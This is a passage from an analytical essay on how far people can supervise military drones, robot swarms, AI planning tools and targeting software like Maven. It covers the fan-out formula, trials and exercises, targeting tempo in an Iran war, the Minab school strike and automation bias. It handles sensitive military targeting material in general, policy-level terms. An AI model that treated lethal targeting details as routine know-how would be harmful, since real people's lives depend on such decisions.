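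fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls from seven to 120/40 + 1 = 4. The effect of waiting was tested in a simulation in which an operator supervised four aircraft attacking enemy air defences. The aircraft started with routes and targets, and the operator changed the plan when threats moved and, in some cases, armed and fired the weapons. Including waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, which would reduce the seven drones in the example to two. The cut was mostly because operators had not noticed that an aircraft needed them. Even in a highly automated version, in which operators only had to deal with exceptions, the cut was 36%.

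Cummings and Mitchell stress that the formula gives an upper limit. Its inputs are also hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tried to measure neglect time in advance by placing simulated robots at random points and timing how long they ran before getting stuck. The results were consistently too high. Operators redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with long ones. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. A soldier who has watched a drone fly into a tree will probably check on the next one more often, even if its software is better.

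Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood expect it to rise with the number of robots, because the operator has to work out which one needs help and then remember what it was doing. However, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations in which the largest manageable team always equalled or exceeded the fan-out estimate, partly because the order in which a person attends to the robots matters. But those robots were surveying an area without enemy interference.

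### Jamming, firefights and the quality of decisions

The table applies the later formula to four situations. The figures for jamming and the firefight are invented, but the direction of each change is realistic.

| Situation | Neglect time (s) | Interaction time (s) | Waiting time (s) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, no waiting | 120 | 20 | 0 | 7 |
| Quiet, some waiting | 120 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
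| Partial jamming | 120 | 40 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Firefight | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1.5 |

Partial jamming makes each interaction longer, because the operator has to repeat orders and wait for pictures, and it may delay a drone's request for help. A firefight mainly shortens neglect time, since a plan that was good for two minutes may now be good for only 30 seconds. It also tends to make all the machines need help at once, which an average does not show. If all seven drones call together and each takes 20 seconds, the last one waits two minutes.

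When the link fails completely, the formula no longer describes supervision, because a long neglect time then means only that the machine can continue with its last orders. According to *GURU (2026)*, a paper on software for running complex operations, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA reported that military drones normally needed at least one operator each. Its CODE programme tried having one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. Aircraft that can work this way are valuable for a search, but while the link is down, the commander influences them only through instructions given beforehand.

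The estimate also doesn't measure the quality of each decision. If the operator in the example gives approval after five seconds instead of 20, the fan-out rises from seven to 25, even if the operator has stopped looking at the pictures. If checking a target properly takes two minutes, the fan-out falls to two. Fan-out also grows with neglect time, so it would be highest for a weapon that operated without any human input. An army that compared designs by this measure alone would therefore move towards full delegation.

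Fan-out doesn't measure the value of checking what the machines report. *Multi-Agent Autonomy (2021)* describes a team in a DARPA contest for robots that explore underground, which allowed each team one human supervisor. The team had designed its robots to need very little from that person, but at the first event the supervisor noticed that they sometimes reported the wrong objects or gave the wrong locations. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, and the team had to improve the interface to reduce it. Catching false reports takes time and so lowers fan-out, but it may be the most useful thing a supervisor does in combat.

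### The OFFSET swarm trials

DARPA tested much larger groups of robots in its OFFSET programme, which began in 2017. According to *DARPA's OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment (2021)*, small infantry units were meant to one day use large teams of air and ground robots in cities. Two groups, led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, built competing systems and brought them to a final trial in November 2021 at an urban training site at Fort Campbell.

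Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the two people who took turns commanding the Raytheon group's swarm. The robots were small quadcopters and ground rovers costing roughly $750 to $3,900 each. The commander stood in a building, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed their positions on a model of the town.

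The team wrote a plan in phases before each mission. The commander started the phases and added orders, such as surveying the outside of a building. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and adjusts it to the conditions. If the commander did not name robots for a task, software chose them. The software also planned their routes, tried to free robots that were blocking each other, and could replace a drone with a low battery.

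Identifying targets was far easier than in a war. Civilians, enemies, explosives and high-value targets were represented by printed tags that the robots' cameras could read easily. A robot looked up each tag in a table, and the result triggered any response it needed to make. The commander decided where to search and when to move against a high-value target, but never had to judge from a blurred picture whether somebody was a fighter.

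Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated workload on a scale of 0 to 100, with overload starting at 60. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%, were in the overload range. Overload occurred in eight of the shifts, and the longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots.

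The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles. On November 16, when visitors came to watch, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The total reached 103 later in the shift, after the team had added simulated vehicles. These totals count every vehicle that went out at some point, so they don't show how many were active at once. The next day the commander had more than 100 vehicles under orders at the same time, but they were simulated. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation (2023)* describes another system in the programme and gives a target of more than 150 vehicles per operator.

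The pattern of overload is more informative than the average. While the visitors were watching, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with under 5% afterwards. Drones had blocked one another above the launch area, and the commander was giving extra orders to clear them instead of waiting for the software to do it. The longest spell of overload came the next day, when the communications network kept failing and the commander struggled to get orders through. The team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated vehicles at the time, so the number of robots had little to do with the overload. An enemy with a jammer would try to cause the same kind of communications failure.

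One commander reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose the vehicles. On an early shift, the software was mixing real and simulated drones, and the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Starting a prepared plan, by contrast, hardly changed the workload. Much of the supervision had therefore taken place before the mission, when there was time to think.

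A second commander may also help. On the last shift, the two commanders divided their part of the town between them and sent out 110 different vehicles. The team measured one commander's workload, which never reached the overload range, but repeated network failures left long periods with little to do.

Soldiers would probably not get the same results, because both commanders were developers of the system and had been on the project since 2017. The available eye tracker did not work with the headset, so Adams and colleagues used a model to estimate visual workload, although watching dozens of moving objects was probably a large part of the job. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload. Even accurate workload figures would not show whether the commanders made good decisions, since a person can be comfortable while making poor ones. The trials are good evidence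 that one person can direct the movements of a large swarm, but they provide almost no evidence about whether that person could responsibly approve its attacks.

### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

The air forces closest to fielding mixed teams are starting with much smaller ones. The US Air Force is buying "collaborative combat aircraft", jet-powered drones that will accompany crewed fighters. The two models are Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026.

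The YFQ-44A made the programme's first live shot in July 2026, firing an inert air-to-air missile at a target that existed only as digital data (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The Air Force said that the aircraft will not release weapons autonomously and that a human operator always makes this decision. In November, the YFQ-42A also launched a missile at a digital target, this time from an internal weapons bay, according to *Indian Defense News' Collaborative Combat Aircraft History (2026)*.

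A test in October came closer to teaming as the Air Force imagines it. *Airforce Technology's F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* describes how the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave high-level commands to one YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or tasks, so it is hard to tell how much the software decided on its own.

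The loop labels are confusing here. Taylor (2025), in *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing*, cites a statement by Anduril that the operator was "on the loop" during the first flights, while the Air Force has promised to keep a person in the loop for weapons use. Both descriptions can be correct because Anduril's refers to flying the aircraft, not firing weapons.

Public accounts of these tests do not describe a fighter pilot directing several drones, approving their shots and fighting at the same time. The pilot in the October test directed one drone while flying a fighter, which presumably left less attention for the drone than a ground operator would have. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready drones by 2032, according to *ExecutiveGov's F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. If each drone in the air needed its own supervisor, the service would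 gain aircraft and protect pilots but would need nearly as many people.

Australia's Boeing-built MQ-28 Ghost Bat divides the work in a similar way. In December 2025 it shot down a target with an air-to-air missile. *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) reports that an F/A-18F fighter supplied the targeting data while an E-7A radar aircraft provided command and control. *Canberra kusi Berlin dronami bojowymi MQ-28A Ghost Bat*, an article from the Polish news site Portal Obronny, says the operator gave just four commands: take off, set up a patrol, intercept the target and fire. That is very little interaction for a whole mission, but two crewed aircraft were supporting a single drone, so the test doesn't show that such a team needs few people.

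The MQ-28 then dropped its first bomb in a test that *Australian Defence Magazine's Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike (2026)* reported on December 1. The aircraft flew itself to a suitable release point while keeping its distance from simulated threats, but it attacked the designated ground target only after a Boeing operator at a control station gave permission. Australia expects to have ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028.

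The MQ-28 has also taken part in Valiant Shield, a large multinational exercise in the Pacific. *AVweb's MQ-28 Ghost Bat To Join Valiant Shield Exercise* says it was due to join both defensive and offensive missions against aircraft, with a person involved in critical decisions. An exercise can show whether the aircraft fits into a larger force. But the exercise and all of the missile and bomb tests are demonstrations, and none of them shows how the teams would cope with an enemy jamming their links and shooting at them.

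### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots are much less autonomous than these aircraft, but they have been used in combat. In the remotely controlled assault of December 2024, the operators made nearly all the decisions, including where each robot went and when it fired. Many other Ukrainian ground robots do support work, such as carrying supplies forward and bringing wounded soldiers back.

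A robot that someone drives by video has a neglect time of a few seconds at most, so its fan-out is barely more than one. An assault with ten of them could require ten drivers, as well as pilots for the drones overhead. The assault may need as many soldiers as before, or more, but they no longer cross open ground under fire, which can matter a great deal to an army short of infantry.

This is stronger evidence than a test over a desert range, because the enemy was real. It is also selective, since armies have more reason to publicise successful assaults than failures. It doesn't show how well one person could supervise several armed ground robots, because these operators were mostly driving them. It also provides little evidence about the drones that reportedly attacked without a link, which had no supervisor after launch.

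### Air, land and sea

Aircraft have taken over more of the work, while ground robots have seen combat in a form closer to remote control, so whether teaming has advanced faster in the air than on land depends on the measure used. The difference is partly due to obstacles. Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that travels in a set direction until something blocks it. The more trees and rocks there are, the sooner it stops and the shorter its neglect time. A jet at high altitude meets almost no obstacles, whereas a ground robot meets ditches, kerbs, steps and rubble.

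The same difficulty affects aircraft that fly low. In the OFFSET trials, drones flying between buildings had to avoid trees and power lines, and often lost contact. The difficulty therefore depends mainly on whether the space is open or cluttered, and most airspace is open.

Radio also reaches farther from a height. By the horizon formula used earlier for the ship's radar, an aircraft at 10,000 metres has a line of sight of about 425 kilometres to an antenna 10 metres above the ground. Between a robot's antenna at 1 metre and an operator's at 2 metres, it would be about 10 kilometres on flat land, and far less with a wood or a row of houses in the way. A relay drone overhead can restore much of this range, but somebody then has to look after the relay too.

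Land robots can stop when something goes wrong, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying and eventually land. This helps explain why Ukraine can send crude ground robots into battle while the US Air Force spends years testing its drones. Another reason is that the robots are cheap enough to lose. The Air Force's drone programme is far more expensive, with a budget request of $2.37 billion for 2027 alone.

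Supervision is in some ways easier at sea than on land. A surface vessel far from the coast meets few obstacles and moves slowly, so it can often go a long time without help. An underwater vehicle may go even longer, but it usually has to surface to communicate, and Cummings and Mitchell note that waiting on the surface for an answer can be extremely hazardous. One officer might be responsible for a dozen such vehicles and hear from each only once a day. The fan-out would be high, but for most of that day the officer could not change what the vehicles did.

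### What the machines cost a unit

A robot team needs more staff than the person giving orders. In the OFFSET trials, other people laid out the vehicles, watched for accidents, ran the software that relayed the commander's orders, and changed batteries. Someone also walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to "revive" drones that the simulated enemy had put out of action. The team averaged 13.5 hours a day at the site. One person did command 100 robots, but saying that one person ran them is misleading because it leaves out the rest of the team's labour.

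Changing batteries alone can occupy several people. The drones in the trials flew for roughly 10 to 20 minutes on a charge. At 15 minutes each, keeping 80 drones in the air would take 320 battery changes an hour, or more than five a minute. DARPA reports that one company demonstrated carriers that could launch, recover and charge up to 80 drones automatically. But the carriers also need transport, power and repairs, and they give the enemy another target.

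Larger aircraft pose a similar problem. *Military Embedded Systems' Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise (2026)* describes an exercise in Nevada in which crews practised servicing, refuelling, arming and relaunching the YFQ-44A, and assessed what they would need to operate it from scattered bases. *Portfolio's Megtörtént a nagy áttörés az amerikai teszten (2026)*, a Hungarian news article, argues that the savings depend on maintenance, communications, training and software support. It adds that a drone needing constant, dedicated supervision from the ground only moves the workload from the cockpit to the control station.

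Attention is the scarcest resource in a small unit. The OFFSET commander worked from a protected room with, in principle, a reliable link, whereas a soldier who puts on a headset in a ditch can no longer see the treeline. Suppose the platoon at the farm has 30 soldiers. One supervises the machines, another handles batteries and repairs, and a third guards the supervisor, so a tenth of the platoon is occupied with three machines. This is worthwhile if the drones find the machine gun before anyone has to cross the field, but not if the link keeps dropping and the supervisor spends the fight trying to restore it.

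## Planning and targeting with AI in headquarters

A headquarters has more people than a platoon and usually more time, but far more decisions to make. Its machines are mostly software rather than robots. The software proposes targets, weapons or whole plans, and an officer accepts, changes or rejects them. The main question is how much the officer adds to a plan that software has drafted.

In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force's main experiments with planning software, describes a person in the loop as someone who helps to create the decision. A person on the loop only makes the final choice, after the computer has produced, sorted and ranked all the recommendations. By the usual definition, both are in the loop, because the software waits for approval. Ohlund's distinction is more useful in a headquarters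 because it shows how much of the thinking the person did.

### From a target to a course of action

A course of action sets out which forces will do what, when, and with what support. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, describes the three that lead from a target to a plan.

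1. Staff give the software the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and data on the available forces, such as each missile's chance of destroying a given target. If they change any of this, every later option may change too.
2. The software lists what the force could do about the battery, such as bombing it, jamming its radar or watching it. Staff can remove an action, for example because they would rather learn where the battery gets its supplies.
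3. For each action, the software ranks the aircraft, ships and weapons that could carry it out. Staff can choose one lower on the list.
4. The software adds tankers, jammers, sensors and timings to make a full course of action. Staff can change the route or delay the attack.
5. The commander picks a plan, sends it back or rejects it.

An officer who makes an early estimate, such as how long a target will stay in place, can have more influence on an attack than one who later approves the top-ranked option. Suppose a bomber has a 90% chance of destroying an enemy battery but needs 40 minutes to get there, while a ship's missile has a 75% chance and needs ten. The bomber should rank first if staff expect the battery to stay for an hour, but the missile should if they expect it to leave in 20 minutes.

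Staff cannot choose an option that the software leaves out, but the software can also suggest options they would have missed. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that they would automatically have sent a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate, when a satellite might have done the job without risking a crew.

### The DASH experiments

The Air Force tests such tools in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event in Las Vegas, companies build software alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The managers' problems take minutes or an hour rather than days, so the experiments are closer to the tactical level than campaign planning is. The published results mix measurements of people alone, software alone and the two together.

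The first sprint, in April 2025, tested the second step in the list above, which the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity". *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that four companies and a military coding team built tools for American and Canadian battle managers. The battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing equipment and then a similar one with the new tools, which cut their average decision time to a seventh. That result is for people using the software, while the other results compare the software's output with that of people alone. The software responded to more than twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

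The battle managers had practised on one scenario before they used the tools, which probably helped them a little, but practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times faster. A bigger weakness is that Henley gives no error rate for the people using the tools, so it is hard to tell whether their faster decisions were also better.

The second sprint, in July 2025, tested "match effectors", the choice of a weapon system for a target. Six companies and a military team took part. The final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools, but the figures in the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) are mainly for the software. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds, was about as accurate as the human teams and produced 30 times as many options. Two companies' tools each generated more than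 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours to review them, so in practice the software's ranking would determine which ones anybody saw.

Estimates of the speed-up in this sprint range from 16 to 400 times. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. A general working on the programme said the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to generate three. That makes the software about 120 times faster per batch, or 400 times faster per plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses the 400 figure.

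The general added that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes one kind of mistake, choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Someone has to check the weather to catch this, and none of the speed figures includes the time for that check. Such mistakes are consistent with the finding that the software was about as accurate as people, who also make plans that don't work. There is little evidence about how people and the software performed together. One airman told DefenseScoop that matching a weapon to a target took about ten minutes by hand and was much faster with the tool.

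The third sprint, in September 2025, tested tools for generating full courses of action. Six companies and a military team built the tools, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options people produced. The software generated its plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes.

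Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes the experiment's conditions, which make the comparison between AI tools and human planners less one-sided than it looks.

- The problems were deliberately unfamiliar. Most of the people had trained for air operations, but they also had to plan how to protect a disabled navy vessel, for example. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare.
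- They had one hour, under deliberate pressure, and about 20 pages of briefing documents to remember.
- The company behind the best tool had prepared its data thoroughly, putting every spreadsheet and narrative into a form that the software could use.
- Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, and none of the companies' tools was ready for use in a real headquarters.

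Some of these conditions are fair, since staff in a war would also face unfamiliar problems with too little time. The prepared data are a more serious limitation, because someone would have to keep preparing new data as the situation changed. The 97% is also the result for the best of several tools, and neither account gives an average.

The sprint compared software alone with people alone, so the result supports delegation as much as teaming. If 97% of the software's plans work and only 48% of people's do, a supporter of delegation can fairly ask why people should be involved at all. The answer depends on how well people check plans, and they may be much better at checking plans than at writing them. As with proposed targets, a reviewer adds safety only by catching the software's mistakes. Rejecting a good plan by mistake does less harm than rejecting a valid target, though, because the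 software can easily produce more plans.

A lieutenant who took part in the sprint told Henley that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave the crew a good starting point. This suggests that people improved the plans, but it is one person's impression.

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three functions in a larger event called MASH, where each tool passed its results to the next. Six companies and a military team built the tools, and members of the Space Force served as operators for the first time. One captain told Henley that a week earlier a single tasking had taken their team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes each for people and software together. This is one team's account, and a week of practice may explain part of the improvement. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force,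 Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, the data were still being analyzed.

Linking the tools also lets errors accumulate. If each step is valid 97% of the time and the errors are independent, all three steps will be valid 91% of the time, and all steps in a 13-step chain only 67% of the time. People who check the work between steps could prevent some of these failures, which is a better argument for teaming than the single-function results.

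The latest sprint took place in July 2026. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, the official U.S. Air Force account published in September, reports that the sprint's tools recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action, and that the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working. A member of the Space Force led the crew, which also included Air Force battle managers. Software measured the crew's performance with and without the companies' tools. This is a suitable way to compare people with human-machine teams, but Henley publishes no performance figures. The Air Force would also need to score the software alone on the same problems to find out whether the people improved its results.

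### What Maven does for a targeting staff

Unlike the DASH tools, the Maven Smart System is already widely used. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates, based on Palantir's growth claims, that it now has roughly 80,000. From one screen, a user can compare available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, override the software's suggestion, and order the attack.

Staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, says they spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, software could give people more time to think about each target while speeding up the whole process. Commanders could also use the time saved to attack more targets.

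Sources disagree about the role of Anthropic's Claude, the language model used in Maven at the start of the Iran war. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets. The Washington Post, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Both could be true if staff used Claude to request lists that other models produced. Even then, a language model that summarises a target's file can leave out a fact that would have stopped the attack.

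Anthropic, the supplier, distinguished between decision support and full delegation. According to CSIS, it refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges defence contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic is challenging the decision in court.

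The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in a targeting cell of about 20 people. The cell matched the performance of a US targeting cell in the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and was considered the most efficient in US history.

This comparison of people using Maven with people using older tools is evidence about teaming. It is good evidence that a small staff can do a lot with the software, but Probasco doesn't publish the measure of performance or an error rate. The exercises ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, so the staff didn't have to worry about killing nearby civilians. The figure of 20 also leaves out the 21 or more software companies that helped build the system.

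Army leaders hope to go further and have firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If one cell of 20 people made them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

### 1,000 targets in 24 hours

American forces came closer to such a pace in the war with Iran. They struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These numbers measure output, not accuracy. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed.

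A single cell reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have less than a minute and a half for each. The military has not published how it divided the work, but if we assume that 20 cells shared it around the clock, each cell would handle 50 targets and have about 29 minutes per target. At the later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, the same cells would have between 58 and 96 minutes per target.

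In 29 minutes, the cell has to confirm that the target is what the file describes, match a weapon to it, estimate the harm to civilians, get legal advice and write the orders. If the last four jobs take three-quarters of the time, about seven minutes remain for confirming the target. The full 29 minutes would seem reasonable for a check by several people. If software now does all the collecting, 29 minutes allows as much analysis as staff once managed in 16 hours, by Cukor's estimate.

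Prior planning changes this calculation. Staff build databases of possible targets and no-strike lists before a war, so many of the 1,000 targets may have received hours of attention months earlier. If staff had prepared 800 of them in advance and each needed only a ten-minute recheck on the day, the rechecks would take 8,000 of the 20 cells' 28,800 minutes, leaving 104 minutes for each of the 200 new targets. Skipping the rechecks would raise that to 144 minutes, which gives a hurried staff a strong reason to rely on the earlier work without checking it.

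### The recheck that failed at Minab

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported new details about the primary school in Minab from an internal Pentagon inquiry that is still unpublished. The US military's main database listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells the Bloomberg report. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the neighbouring base by 2017 and a football pitch by 2018. American intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

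Officials also told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that the military had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some personnel at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

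These accounts, more than the early reports, support the view that the targeting process had outpaced the checks. They do not show that software chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. According to Klare, officials had told the New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error and not new technology. But the two are hard to separate here, because some staff apparently expected the software to catch outdated intelligence, while its supplier considered that the military's job, so each could assume the other was checking.

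More review time would have prevented the strike only if someone had used it to check a recent image. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. Requiring a new image of every old target would have taken far less time than investigating each one from the beginning. Since the attack, Palantir has built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These tools would help, provided staff do not respond by checking even less themselves, a form of automation bias.

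The case also casts doubt on CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour. The software may well make that possible, but whether it happens depends on how many targets the commander demands and who is responsible for checking old information.

### The dispute over Lavender and Gospel

The American campaign quickly drew comparisons with Israel's use of AI in Gaza, as RUSI notes. Israel has used two systems there, Gospel, which recommends places to attack, such as buildings, and Lavender, which deals with people. Critics say Gospel produces targets faster than staff can examine them, while Israel's army says analysts check its recommendations.

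Israel also disputes the intelligence officers' testimony about Lavender, including the 20-second checks, and describes the system as only a database for organising intelligence.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) partly support Israel's side. Citing a 2024 report by Dwoskin, they conclude that early accounts of officers having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted under the rules of engagement.

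These three accounts do not settle the matter. The officers were anonymous and may have described only the practice they saw, Israel has an interest in defending its conduct, and Kahn and colleagues discuss the controversy only in a footnote. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how often they rejected one would be much better evidence.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, however, one of the most important decisions was the level of confidence that commanders accepted before any officer looked at a name. Accepting a lower level makes the list longer and usually increases the share of mistakes. At the error rate the officers reported, about one in ten, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 who were wrongly marked. Officers who checked each name carefully could remove some of them, but they would be correcting errors their commanders had already decided to tolerate.

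## Whether people correct the machine

Human review makes a human-machine team safer than a fully delegated weapon only if people catch the machine's mistakes. That depends partly on how much they trust the machine and whether that trust is justified.

### Too much trust and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of it. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as approving an attack on a tractor that software has labelled a tank. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, such as overlooking a tank that the software missed. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the more reliable source, as when an officer dismisses a correct warning that a building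 is a clinic.

Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a machine as much as its reliability justifies, but people can rely on it the right amount on average and still correct the wrong outputs. Suppose software labels vehicles as friendly or hostile and is right 90% of the time. A soldier who accepts a random 90% of the labels and reverses the rest will be right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which is worse than accepting all of them. Reversing labels helps only if more than half of the reversed labels were wrong, so the soldier has to know when the software tends to fail or have other information about the vehicle.

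### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Air defence crews have killed people both by accepting a machine's mistake and by overruling a machine that was right. During the invasion of Iraq in late March and early April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the Patriot had misidentified both aircraft as enemy missiles.

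The Patriot can wait for an operator to authorise each shot or, in its automatic mode, fire unless somebody stops it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, had argued against using the automatic mode there since before the Patriot entered service.

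After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to give people a chance to recheck a target before anything fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". The director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed the F/A-18.

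Hawley blames the Army for trusting the system naively and for not preparing crews to supervise it. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the general who requested a review of the shootdowns was also worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". Unwarranted trust describes the Army's general approach better than it describes the F/A-18 case. In that case, the director either did not know or did not remember what the order would do, rather than deciding to believe the machine. The director also did not realise that theirs was the last human checkpoint. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley as writing that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", which means that a force can end up with full delegation without choosing it.

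The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the approaching Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and relied on their own judgement. This is algorithm aversion in the sense that they discarded the better source. It does not show that they distrusted Aegis in general, because the overload that CNAS blames for the error could make people misread or ignore a display they normally trust.

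Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute the contrast partly to differences between the two services. They describe the Army's use of the Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human. Two accidents can't show which policy is safer. Deferring to Aegis would have spared the airliner, and questioning the Patriot more might have spared the Tornado. A general instruction to trust machines less would therefore prevent some accidents and cause others.

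### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

The study by Kahn and colleagues that discusses Lavender in a footnote is mainly an experiment on automation bias. It repeats a task from an earlier survey that tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe that survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

Participants had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by the taper of its wings, its wing tips and its tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In the test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most test rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either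 extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits. The pattern is plausible, but the survey measured how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right, so it shows how much they relied on AI rather than how many mistakes this caused. There were also few people at the top of the scale, with only 25 participants answering both quiz questions about AI correctly.

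In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. For the main analysis, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could check all three features of the aircraft against a guide and so could tell when the advice was wrong.

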